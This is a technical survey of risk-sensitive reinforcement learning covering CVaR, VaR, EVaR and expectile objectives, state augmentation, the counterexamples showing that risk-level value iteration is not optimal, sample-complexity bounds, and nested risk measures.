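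After training, the agent searches over targets for each level, so one training run provides policies for all levels. In a test where a robot crosses a grid with craters, Q-learning closely matched value iteration at most levels. The two differed slightly between levels 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The experiments cover only tabular problems. The operator applies to continuous surpluses, but the convergence proof for Q-learning does not extend to neural networks.

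### What distributional dynamic programming can optimise

An agent can also store the distribution of the return for each state and surplus, and choose the action whose distribution of surplus plus return has the highest value under some measure $K$. Ávila Pires and colleagues call the surplus "stock" and ask which measures this method can optimise.

Tracking the surplus makes the translation condition in the test of Marthe and colleagues unnecessary, because the agent applies $K$ to the surplus plus the return, which already includes earlier rewards. The other condition, independence, is still required. If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good from a random one. Discounting adds the condition that multiplying all outcomes by $\gamma$ must not change how $K$ ranks distributions.

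These conditions are sufficient in finite problems. They are also necessary, because if either fails, there is a decision problem in which acting greedily on an optimal return distribution gives a suboptimal policy. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, the proof also requires $K$ to be Lipschitz, meaning that $K$ changes by at most a constant multiple of the average change in the outcomes.

Every expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(\cdot)]$ satisfies independence, so the method can optimise all of them in finite, undiscounted problems. With discounting, $f(x) - f(0)$ must scale by a fixed factor when $x$ shrinks by $\gamma$. The results for some common functions, with the expectile and exponential rows following from the general conditions, are:

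| Objective | f(x) | Finite, undiscounted | Finite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $x$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner problem for CVaR | $\min(x,0)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner problem for the expectile | $\alpha\max(x,0) + (1-\alpha)\min(x,0)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared distance to a target | $-x^2$ | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of beating a target | 1 if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
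| Exponential utility, fixed β | $-e^{-\beta x}$ | Yes | No | No |

Tracking accumulated reward solves only the inner problems of CVaR and the expectile, with $y$ or $e$ fixed. As measures of the whole return, both still violate independence, as in version B, even when the agent stores the surplus. The agent must therefore search over $y$ or $e$ outside the recursion.

The failure for the probability of beating a target happens because the agent can keep postponing its reward. Suppose the agent maximises the probability of a return above 0, and can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or collect nothing and face the same choice again. Discounting shrinks a delayed reward but leaves it positive, so waiting always has the same optimal value as collecting. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects anything, even if its calculation starts from the optimal return distribution.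 A Lipschitz utility prevents this, because a reward delayed by $n$ steps can add at most a constant times $\gamma^n$ to the value.

Whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary is an open question. Ávila Pires and colleagues also found that the method can optimise some measures other than expected utilities over a finite horizon, but whether it can optimise any such measures over a discounted infinite horizon is unknown.

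### How many samples the agent needs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate them from samples and solve the augmented problem in the estimated model. Chávez and Li bound the number of samples this takes. They assume $T$ stages, payments between 0 and 1 at each stage, and a simulator that can draw the next state for any state and action. They consider risk measures that can be computed by choosing a parameter to optimise an expectation, as CVaR can by choosing $y$.

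To estimate the best CVaR within $\varepsilon$, it is enough to draw on the order of

$$\frac{T^3}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

samples for each state-action pair at each stage, up to logarithmic factors. The total is $T$ times the number of state-action pairs times this. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the bound on the total by sixteen, while halving either the error or the level multiplies it by four. At $\alpha = 1$ it matches the best possible rate for the mean. The running total thus adds only logarithmic factors to the number of samples, because the agent knows exactly how the total changes and has to estimate only the original transitions.

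Evaluating a fixed policy takes fewer samples by a factor of $T$ if its action probabilities change gradually with the running total. Optimal policies switch actions abruptly, as at the threshold of 33.3 in version A. The proof therefore replaces the optimal policy with a nearly optimal one that randomises around each switch.

The general theorem also implies a bound for the expectile. The function in the expectile's inner problem has a slope of at most $1-\alpha$, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in $M$ moves the zero of $M$ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. The bound therefore has the factor $((1-\alpha)/\alpha)^2$ where the CVaR bound has $1/\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 81 for the expectile and 100 for CVaR. These are the squares of the largest densities in the two risk envelopes.

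For other measures the bounds can be much worse. Chávez and Li study worst-case means over all distributions within a given divergence $\tau$ of the true one. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence with $\tau = \ln(1/\alpha)$, this is EVaR, and the bound grows exponentially in $T\tau/\varepsilon$. For the chi-squared divergence it grows like $T^5\tau^2/\varepsilon^4$ per pair and stage. EVaR's bound is worse than CVaR's because its risk envelope allows a very large weight on an outcome too rare to appear in the sample, while CVaR's never multiplies a probability by more than $1/\alpha$. Chávez and Li note that the exponential dependence on accuracy is unavoidable in general, even with a single stage. Whether the dependence on the horizon can be improved is an open question.

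Another kind of bound limits the value an agent loses while it learns. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an agent that never sees numerical rewards. After each of $K$ runs, a person compares the run with a fixed reference, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers. The agent plans with running-total augmentation under its current reward estimates. If it knows the transition probabilities, its total loss in CVaR grows like $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$ plus a term proportional to $C/\alpha$. The level $\alpha$ affects the second term more because an adversary can concentrate its false answers on the worst runs, each of which CVaR may weight by $1/\alpha$, whereas ordinary noise is spread over all runs. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, its loss includes a term of order $\sqrt{K}/\alpha$, so its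 average loss per run falls below $\varepsilon$ only after a number of runs proportional to $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$. The bound for a simulator depends on level and accuracy in the same way.

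## Tracking a risk level instead, and why it fails for CVaR

Risk-level augmentation stores a current risk level with each state instead of the running total. Many researchers chose it because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid suits every problem, whereas a grid for running totals must grow with the rewards and the discount factor. They also expected one computation to yield optimal policies for all starting levels. The method evaluates an ordinary fixed policy correctly, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can fail to find the best policy.

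### Splitting CVaR across the next states

The method rests on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. Fix a policy, and let $p_s$ be the probability that the next state is $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \min_{w} \sum_s w_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha w_s/p_s}[Z \mid s],$$

where the weights $w_s$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy $w_s \le p_s/\alpha$. We can picture an adversary who chooses the weights to make the result as bad as possible. The new risk level $\alpha w_s/p_s$ is the share of runs through $s$ that belong to the overall tail.

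At level 0.5, the tail of the risky plan in version A is its worst half, which consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and the payment of 10 in $s_2$ with probability 0.3. Each state has probability 0.5, so the tail contains 0.4 of the runs through $s_1$ and 0.6 of the runs through $s_2$. The weights are also 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula gives 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14, the CVaR of the plan.

Hau and colleagues prove the formula from the risk envelope. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can produce by multiplying probabilities by at most $1/\alpha$. Suppose the adversary first chooses the total probability $w_s$ of each state. Within state $s$, the conditional probability of an outcome can then grow by a factor of at most $p_s/(\alpha w_s)$. This limit defines CVaR at level $\alpha w_s/p_s$, so the lowest mean within $s$ is that CVaR. Minimizing the average of these CVaRs, weighted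 by $w_s$, over the choice of $w$ gives the formula.

### Value iteration over states and risk levels

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this formula into an algorithm for finding policies. For rewards, their equation is

$$V(s,\ell) = \max_a \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s', \ell\,\xi(s')) \,\bigr],$$

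where $\ell$ is the current risk level. The multipliers $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/\ell$ and average to 1 under the transition probabilities. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of risk levels for each state and an initial guess for $V$.
2. For each state, grid level and action, find the worst multipliers, interpolating $V$ between grid levels. This is a tractable convex problem as long as $\ell V(s,\ell)$ is convex in $\ell$, and each update preserves that property.
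3. Store the value of the best action, and repeat until the values settle. The exact operation is a contraction with factor $\gamma$.
4. To act, start at $\ell = \alpha$ and take the stored action. After a move to $s'$, multiply $\ell$ by the stored $\xi(s')$.

Chow and colleagues stated that $V(s,\ell)$ is the best achievable CVaR from state $s$ at level $\ell$, and that the resulting policy attains it. They tested the algorithm on path-planning problems with thousands of states.

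They also proved a result about fixed policies that does hold. The CVaR of the return equals its worst-case mean when an adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, provided the product of the multipliers along any run is at most $1/\alpha$. At level 0.2 this limit is 5, so an adversary that makes one transition five times as likely can't make later transitions in that run more likely. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore also protects itself against limited errors in its model.

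### The counterexample: 4 against 0

Hau and colleagues used version A at level 0.5 to refute the optimality claim. Because each starting state also has probability 0.5, the risk level in a state equals the adversary's weight on it. Let $w$ be the weight on $s_1$, so the weight on $s_2$ is $1-w$.

The safe action pays 0 in $s_1$, so its weighted value is

$$\theta_{\text{safe}}(w) = w \times 0 + (1-w) \times 10 = 10 - 10w .$$

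For the gamble we need $w$ times its CVaR at level $w$. Up to $w = 0.4$ the tail contains only the loss, and the product is $-50w$. Beyond that, the tail contains the whole loss and some of the prize, and the product is $0.4 \times (-50) + (w - 0.4) \times 100 = 100w - 60$. Adding $10(1-w)$ for $s_2$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{risky}}(w) = \begin{cases} 10 - 60w & \text{if } w \le 0.4,\\ 90w - 50 & \text{if } w \ge 0.4. \end{cases}$$

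| Weight on $s_1$ | Risky | Safe | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest value in its column, −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. Value iteration instead picks the better action at each weight and then minimises over weights. The result is the lowest value in the last column, 4, which no policy achieves.

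Repeating the calculation for every $\alpha$ shows that the recursion's value for version A is too high between 0.3 and 0.8 and correct everywhere else. An experiment on this problem at level 0.1 or 0.9 would therefore not reveal the error.

### The false step

The error is an exchange of a maximum and a minimum:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \theta_\pi(w) \;\le\; \min_w \max_\pi \theta_\pi(w) .$$

The left side is the CVaR problem, where the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that policy. On the right side, the adversary picks the weights first and the agent responds. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so the inequality always holds, but Chow and colleagues needed equality.

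Ding and Feinberg (2022), in *Sequential Optimization of CVaR*, described this difference in information. In the game that the recursion solves, the agent sees the risk level the adversary has assigned. In the original problem there is no adversary to observe, and the agent knows only the starting level. They nevertheless claimed that the two problems have the same optimal value, a claim that version A contradicts.

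Minimax theorems justify such exchanges in many games, usually because a player can randomise, but randomising doesn't help here. At level 0.6 in $s_1$, the gamble and the safe payment both have a CVaR of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of −16.7. Mixing two distributions with the same CVaR can change the CVaR, which is also why CVaR isn't elicitable. From the start at level 0.5, an agent that gambles with probability $q$ gets a CVaR of $-14q$, so it should never gamble.

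A finer grid can't close the gap either. The two curves above are exact and give 4 without rounding, so the algorithm converges to 4 as the grid gets finer.

The computed value is still useful as an upper bound on the best CVaR. If a policy from another method has a CVaR close to this bound, that policy is close to optimal.

### When the chosen action is also wrong

In version A the computed value is wrong, but the agent may still act correctly. The adversary's best weight is 0.6, where the two actions tie, and the agent may happen to choose the safe one. Hau and colleagues constructed a second problem in which neither tied action is optimal. The agent again starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, $s_2$ pays 200, and $s_1$ offers three actions:

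| Action in $s_1$ | Payoff | CVaR from the start at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | −600 with probability 0.25, 600 with probability 0.75 | 0 |
| Moderate | −100 or 400 with equal probability | 50 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |

The moderate action is best at level 0.5. Value iteration never chooses it, at any starting level, because in $s_1$ alone it is never the best action. In $s_1$, the safe action has the highest CVaR at levels below 0.5 and the bold action has the highest at levels above 0.5. At 0.5 they tie at 0. From the start at level 0.5, the recursion gives a value of 100 and sends the agent to $s_1$ at level 0.5, where it can take either of the tied actions. The true CVaR is 0 with either action.

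The loss has no upper limit. If the bold gamble is for 6,000 instead of 600, the tie remains at level 0.5. From a starting level of 0.3, the agent also reaches $s_1$ at this tie, and if it then gambles, its CVaR is about −2,383, whereas the safe action would give 0. Hau and colleagues show that, with suitable payoffs and probabilities, the method can choose a suboptimal policy at any starting level strictly between 0 and 1.

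### Inconsistent risk levels

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to the evaluation of policies that depend on the risk level. Once the starting level is fixed, such a policy's behaviour is determined and has a true CVaR. They call the recursion's value minus this true CVaR the evaluation gap. The gap is never negative because the adversary's step-by-step multipliers always combine into permitted weights on whole runs. It can be positive because some permitted weights do not split into valid steps.

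The gap is zero exactly when the worst weights on whole runs are compatible with some assignment of risk levels to histories. The assignment must meet three constraints:

- **Risk propagation.** The level starts at $\alpha$, and at the end of each run it equals $\alpha$ times the weight on that run.
- **State-level envelope.** At every step, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level.
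- **Action selection.** At its assigned level, the policy chooses the action that the agent actually took.

A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the last constraint, so the Pflug–Pichler formula evaluates it correctly. The policy from value iteration can violate that constraint. In the three-action problem at level 0.5, this policy plays safe in $s_1$ at levels up to 0.5 and bold at higher levels. The recursion assigns level 0.5 to both states, so the agent plays safe, and the computed value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100. But the worst half of the actual runs is all the runs through $s_1$, so the first two constraints require a level of 1 there, at which the policy would play bold. No assignment satisfies all three constraints, and the gap is 100.

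The recursion's value depends on a response the agent never makes. If the adversary put more weight on $s_1$, the level there would rise and the agent would switch to the bold gamble, which has a mean of 300. In the recursion, this deters the adversary from adding that weight. In reality, the agent always arrives in $s_1$ at level 0.5 and plays safe.

Godbout and Durand also give a policy without a gap for the same problem. It takes the moderate action in $s_1$ at levels of 0.5 and above, and the safe action below 0.5. This policy is optimal, and the recursion correctly computes its CVaR as 50. Value iteration does not select it because the recursion computes a value of 100 for another policy. It is an open question whether every policy has a gap-free version of this kind at a given starting level. Detecting a gap currently requires separately evaluating the policy's true CVaR, for example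 by simulating runs.

### One policy for all starting levels

Even a perfect algorithm could not provide the second promised advantage. Godbout and Durand proved that in some problems, no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting level. In the three-action problem, the safe action is best for starting levels below 0.375, the moderate action between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the bold action above 0.6875.

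Under the best plan for each of the starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, exactly half of the runs through $s_1$ belong to the overall tail. The risk level in $s_1$ is therefore 0.5 in all three cases, and one policy would have to prescribe three different actions for the same state and level.

They present this as a reason to train a separate policy for each risk level, as they say running-total methods do. Yet one running-total table serves all levels. The two statements are compatible, because a policy with one fixed starting target is generally optimal only for some levels, while the table contains the best action for every surplus. Changing the level only changes the surplus from which the agent starts:

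| Starting level | Best action in $s_1$ | Risk level in $s_1$ | Best target | Surplus in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Moderate | 0.5 | 200 | −200 |
| 0.75 | Bold | 0.5 | 600 | −600 |

The three cases have different surpluses but the same risk level. With a target of 200, for instance, the mean shortfall in $s_1$ is 150 for the moderate action and 200 for each of the others. The risk level is bounded, which makes it easier to put on a grid, but here it leaves out information the agent needs.

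Godbout and Durand still find the bounded grid attractive in practice and suggest looking for risk-level algorithms that are exact for one chosen starting level.

### Why the decomposition works for VaR

VaR also splits across the next states, but its formula contains a maximum where the CVaR formula has a minimum:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z] = \sup_{q}\; \min_s\; \mathrm{VaR}_{q_s}[Z \mid s], \qquad 0 \le q_s \le 1,\quad \sum_s p_s q_s \le \alpha .$$

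VaR is the highest target that the return misses with probability at most $\alpha$. We can divide $\alpha$ among the states, with $q_s$ as the permitted probability of a miss in state $s$. Each state then has a highest target that the return misses with probability at most $q_s$, and the overall target is the lowest of these. The VaR is the highest overall target that any division of $\alpha$ can give.

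The agent chooses both the policy and the division of the budget to maximise the target. The order of two maximisations does not matter, so the agent can fix the division first and optimise the policy afterwards. It can then choose the best action separately in each state, because raising one state's target never lowers another's. Hau and colleagues extend the recursion to any finite horizon and prove that it gives the optimal VaR at every starting level, with a deterministic policy that tracks the remaining budget.

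The running-total method works for CVaR because it also maximises over targets. EVaR is likewise a maximum over the risk-aversion parameter $\beta$, so an agent can optimise it by solving an entropic problem for each $\beta$. Tracking a risk level fails because it relies on writing a coherent measure as a worst-case mean.

Xiaocheng Li, Huaiyang Zhong and Margaret Brandeau had published a very similar VaR recursion in 2022. They intended it for the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues found that it computes the upper one. In version A at level 0.5, the safe plan pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its lower quantile is 0 and its upper quantile is 10. For the risky plan, both quantiles are 10. An agent that wants the best lower quantile should therefore choose the risky plan, but the two plans have the same upper quantile.

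When the objective is the lower quantile, the corrected constraint is the strict inequality $\sum_s p_s q_s < \alpha$. The weak inequality would let the safe plan set $q_{s_1} = 1$ and $q_{s_2} = 0$, which uses all of $\alpha$ on $s_1$. The zeros in $s_1$ would then be ignored, and only the payment of 10 would count.

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) avoids the decomposition. It defines VaR as the lower $\alpha$-quantile of the return, so a policy's VaR exceeds a target exactly when the probability of a return at or below that target is less than $\alpha$. The algorithm starts from any policy and takes its VaR as the target. It then finds the policy that minimises the probability of ending at or below the target, adding the remaining distance to the target as a state variable. If this minimum probability is less than $\alpha$, the new policy has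 a higher VaR, which becomes the next target. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

In version A at level 0.5, the safe plan has a VaR of 0 and ends at or below 0 with probability 0.5. The gamble does so with probability only 0.2, so the algorithm switches to it and raises the target to 10. Both plans end at or below 10 with probability at least 0.7, so the search stops. Xia and Pan prove that the procedure reaches a global optimum, and in their experiments it was more efficient than Li and colleagues' value iteration. They also study the VaR of the reward per step in a process that runs forever. That problem needs no extra state variable, because each target defines an ordinary average-reward problem.

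### Entropic value-at-risk fails even for a fixed policy

In 2022 Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a decomposition for EVaR modelled on the one for CVaR. It keeps the rule that the new level in state $s$ is $\alpha w_s/p_s$ and adds a limit on the relative entropy of the weights. Hau and colleagues showed that this decomposition is wrong even when the agent has no choices to make.

Their example has two equally likely states, one that pays 1 for certain and one that pays 0, with $\alpha = 0.75$. New levels cannot exceed 1, so the proposed formula can raise the weight on the zero from 1/2 to at most 2/3. It therefore gives 1/3, which is the CVaR at level 0.75. EVaR limits only the relative entropy, which allows a weight of about 0.86 on the zero. The true EVaR is about 0.14, less than half the computed value.

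The correct formula treats $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as a budget that the adversary can divide freely. It spends some on changing the probabilities of the states and the rest on changing the outcomes within them:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \inf_{w,\,\ell}\; \sum_s w_s\, \mathrm{EVaR}_{\ell_s}[Z \mid s], \qquad \sum_s w_s \ln\frac{w_s}{p_s} + \sum_s w_s \ln\frac{1}{\ell_s} \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

The levels $\ell_s$ lie between 0 and 1. Ni and Lai's rule corresponds to one permitted division of the budget, so it can only overestimate EVaR. In the example, the payments within each state are certain, so the adversary should use its whole budget on the states. The corrected formula evaluates fixed policies exactly, but it is still a minimum, and optimising a policy with it relies on the same false exchange as for CVaR.

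### Published algorithms affected

Hau and colleagues suspect that the CVaR error went unnoticed because the decomposition does work for evaluating a policy. They credit comments by Yinlam Chow, the first author of the 2015 algorithm, with inspiring their paper. Besides that algorithm, they identify these later works as relying on the false exchange:

- Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek's faster version of the value iteration, from 2019.
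- A 2019 method by Margaret Chapman and colleagues for keeping a system within safe states. Chapman and colleagues had themselves hinted that the exchange might fail.
- A 2019 motion planner by I Ge Jin and colleagues for automated vehicles among human-driven cars.
- A 2021 extension by Marc Rigter and colleagues to agents that are uncertain about the transition probabilities.
- Two 2022 papers by Ding and Feinberg, one of which extends the method to combinations of CVaR and the mean.

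The other paper, Ding and Feinberg's *CVaR Optimization for MDPs*, comes close to the running-total method. Over a finite horizon, $\ell V(s,\ell)$ is piecewise linear in $\ell$, and the algorithm stores the slopes exactly, without a grid. While acting, the agent tracks a slope instead of a risk level. After each step, it subtracts the cost from the slope and divides the result by the discount factor, which is the same update used for a running target.

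The stored actions still come from the false recursion. In version A at level 0.5, the starting slope is 10, which is also one of the best targets. The function for $s_1$ has only the slopes 0 and 100, on either side of 10, and the algorithm allows the action stored for either one. One is the safe action and the other is the gamble, which lowers the CVaR from 0 to −14. The running-total table gives only the safe action at a target of 10.

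## Applying the risk measure at every step

Adding the running total to the state lets an agent keep the static objective. The agent can also keep the original states and switch to the nested objective, which has a Bellman equation because it applies the risk measure at every step. But the agent then maximises a different quantity, which can be far from the risk of its total return.

### The nested Bellman equation

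Write $V(s)$ for the best nested value available from state $s$, and $S'$ for the random next state. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \rho\bigl[\, r(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') \,\bigr].$$

Luo and Delage credit this equation to Andrzej Ruszczyński's 2010 work. If $\rho$ is the mean, it is the ordinary Bellman equation.

The equation works if $\rho$ is monotone and shifts with sure amounts. Suppose that two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. Then $r + \gamma V(S')$ is at most $r + \gamma W(S') + \gamma d$, whatever the next state, and so

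$$\rho[r + \gamma V(S')] \;\le\; \rho[r + \gamma W(S') + \gamma d] \;=\; \rho[r + \gamma W(S')] + \gamma d .$$

The inequality uses monotonicity and the equality uses the shift. Both still hold after taking the maximum over actions, and also with $V$ and $W$ exchanged. One pass of value iteration therefore shrinks the largest difference from $d$ to at most $\gamma d$. With bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and value iteration converges to it at least as fast as the standard guarantee for the mean.

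A stationary Markov policy is also optimal. The Bellman equation implies that $V(s)$ is at least $\rho[r + \gamma V(S')]$ for every action. Applying this inequality $n$ times shows that no policy, even one that uses the full history, gets more than $V(s)$ from $n$ steps of rewards followed by $\gamma^n V$ in the state it reaches. The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, so no policy does better than $V$. A stationary Markov policy that takes a maximising action in every state attains $V$.

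This proof applies to CVaR, the expectile, the entropic risk measure, VaR and EVaR. It does not use coherence or elicitability. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* extends the theory to unbounded costs, but its main infinite-horizon result requires coherence. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011) use a still more general class of "risk maps", which includes measures from behavioural economics. They also solve problems that concern average risk over time.

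The mean minus variance/200 does not qualify, because it is not monotone. Under this measure, a fair coin toss for 0 or 1,000 has a value of 500 − 1,250 = −750, which is worse than a sure 0 even though the toss never yields less than 0. Improving the value of one next state could therefore lower the value of the current state.

Version B of the two-state example shows how the nested objective changes decisions. With CVaR at level 0.7, the nested agent takes the gamble in $s_1$, which loses 50 with probability 0.4. The nested value from the start is −67.3, but the static CVaR of this plan is −85.7, compared with −71.4 for playing safe. With an expectile at level 0.2, the nested agent plays safe in $s_1$ and gets −80, although gambling would give a static expectile of −72. In both cases the nested agent makes the choice that a static agent would make if it replanned on reaching $s_1$, but only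 the nested agent planned that choice from the start.

### An adversary at every step

With a coherent measure, the nested equation describes a game. The measure is a worst-case mean over its risk envelope $\mathcal{Q}$, so

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s')\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\bigr].$$

After each action, an adversary reweights the transitions within an envelope that applies separately at each step. For CVaR at level 0.1, it can make a transition up to ten times as likely at one step and do the same at the next. Chow and colleagues proved that in the static problem, the product of the adversary's multipliers over the whole run can't exceed ten.

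The nested value is a lower bound on the expected return if the true probabilities differ from the agent's model by no more than the envelope allows, even if the errors vary between states and steps. The guarantee does not cover transitions that the model treats as impossible. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* makes this connection between nested risk and model error for coherent measures in general. Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to motivate the nested expectile as a simple form of protection against model error, and prove the contraction property for that case.

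A nested expectile at a level of 1/2 or below never exceeds the static one, so nesting never makes the agent less cautious. The expectile's envelope limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If the weights on whole runs respect this limit, so do their averages over each next state and the relative weights within each state. The step-by-step adversary can therefore copy anything the static adversary does. Nested CVaR, however, can exceed static CVaR. In version B at level 0.7, the static adversary puts all the weight it gives $s_1$ on the loss of 50, which makes that loss 2.5 times as likely within the state. The nested adversary can multiply its probability there by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which is why the nested CVaR of −67.3 was higher than the static −85.7.

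Without discounting or a fixed horizon, the adversary may be able to keep a process running forever. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the process then stops with probability 0.1. The expected total is −10. Under the nested expectile at 0.1, the adversary multiplies the odds of continuing from 9 to 81, and the value is −82. Under nested CVaR at any level up to 0.9, the adversary can make continuing certain, so the value is minus infinity. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, call a system "risk-transient" if its nested risk stays finite. They derive conditions under which this holds, and the corresponding dynamic programming equations.

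One example is the sale of an asset, where the owner can accept the best offer so far or pay to wait for another. The optimal rule is to accept once the worst-case expected improvement from one more offer falls to the cost of waiting. Suppose each offer is 0 or 100 with equal probability and waiting costs 5. A risk-neutral owner would wait for an offer of at least 90. An owner who uses a nested expectile at 0.1 treats the chance of an offer of 100 as 0.1 instead of 0.5, and so accepts any offer of at least 50.

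### Playing the lottery more than once

Two independent plays of the earlier lottery (10 with probability 0.9, −90 otherwise) have a nested CVaR of −180 at level 0.1, which is the total if both plays lose. The adversary makes each loss ten times as likely, and therefore certain, which raises the probability of a double loss from 0.01 to 1. The static CVaR is only −90 because the worst tenth of runs are mostly single losses.

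At level 0.2, the static and nested CVaR are equal for two plays, but for three plays the static CVaR is −84.5 and the nested CVaR is −120. Under the nested expectile at level 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of each loss only to one half, so the probability of losing both of two plays rises to one quarter.

The gap widens with the number of plays. At level 0.1 and without discounting, the values are:

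| Plays | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Static expectile | Nested expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −90 | −90 | −40 | −40 |
| 2 | −90 | −180 | −51.4 | −80 |
| 5 | −140.5 | −450 | −63.6 | −200 |
| 10 | −184.8 | −900 | −89.7 | −400 |
| 20 | −257.3 | −1,800 | −125.3 | −800 |

Gains and losses partly cancel over many plays, so the static values grow roughly with the square root of the number of plays. The nested values grow in proportion to the number of plays, since each play adds its own full risk adjustment. The nested CVaR of ten plays is −900, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion.

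This affects choices as well as values. If the prize rises from 10 to 20, each play has a mean of 9 and an expectile at 0.1 of −35, so an agent with either objective declines a single play. The static agent accepts a package of eleven plays because its expected gains on the total exceed nine times its expected losses. The nested agent values the package at −385 and would decline any number of plays.

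The nested value also depends on when the agent learns the results. If the original lottery is played twice and the agent learns only the total, the gamble is a single step and its CVaR at 0.1 is −90. If the agent learns the results one at a time, the nested CVaR is −180, even though the total has the same distribution and the agent makes no decision in between. Nested measures therefore fall outside the theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer, which rules out almost all measures except entropic ones when a payoff's value must depend only on its distribution.

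### Levels for shorter time steps

A risk level for a nested objective therefore has no fixed meaning unless the step length is also given. To give the original lottery the same value as the static expectile at 0.1, the nested agent would need a level of 1/6 for two plays and about 0.36 for twenty.

Lakshmanan and Pichler (2023), in *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization*, work out how the level should change as steps become very short. For rewards, their rule for a step of length $\Delta t$ is

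$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\beta\,\Delta t}}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is a rate of risk aversion per unit of time. If the level for a one-year step is 0.1, it becomes about 0.38 for a month and 0.48 for a day.

The square root comes from random walks, in which a normal change over a short step has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Near $\alpha = 1/2$, the gap between the mean and the expectile below it is proportional to the standard deviation times the distance of $\alpha$ from 1/2. Both factors shrink like $\sqrt{\Delta t}$, so the gap per step shrinks like $\Delta t$ and the gaps add up to a finite total. For a random walk with variance 1 per unit of time, the total over a period $T$ is $\sqrt{2\beta/\pi}\;T$. If $\alpha$ were fixed below 1/2, the gap per step would shrink only like $\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and the total would grow without limit as the steps became shorter.

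They also derive the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation, by a formal argument. For rewards, risk aversion adds one term to it,

$$-\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{\pi}}\;\Bigl|\,\sigma\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\Bigr| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the volatility of the state $x$. The agent acts as if the state drifted against it by $\sqrt{2\beta/\pi}\,\sigma$, with its volatility unchanged. This is the robust reading again, with an adversary that can change only the drift. Nested EVaR leads to a term of the same form.

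### Randomised policies

If the agent picks its action at random, the definition of the nested objective must specify how to treat that randomness. One option is to apply the risk measure to the joint distribution of the action, the reward and the next state. The other is to compute the risk-adjusted value of each action and take the ordinary mean over actions.

Under CVaR at level 0.6, the earlier coin toss between the two actions in $s_1$ is worth −16.7 if CVaR is applied to the outcomes including the randomness of the toss, and 0 if CVaR is applied to each action separately and the results are averaged.

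Luo and Delage average over the policy's random actions outside the risk measure. A learning agent has to try different actions, and counting this randomness as risk would discourage exploration. They point out that some deterministic policy is optimal under their definition, so the randomness should fade as learning proceeds.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński apply the risk measure to the random choice of action as well as to its outcome, and prove that deterministic policies still suffice for CVaR. They also suffice for the expectile. If gains and losses are measured from the best action's expectile, the weighted expected gains don't exceed the weighted expected losses for any action. The same then holds for any mixture of actions, so no mixture has a higher expectile.

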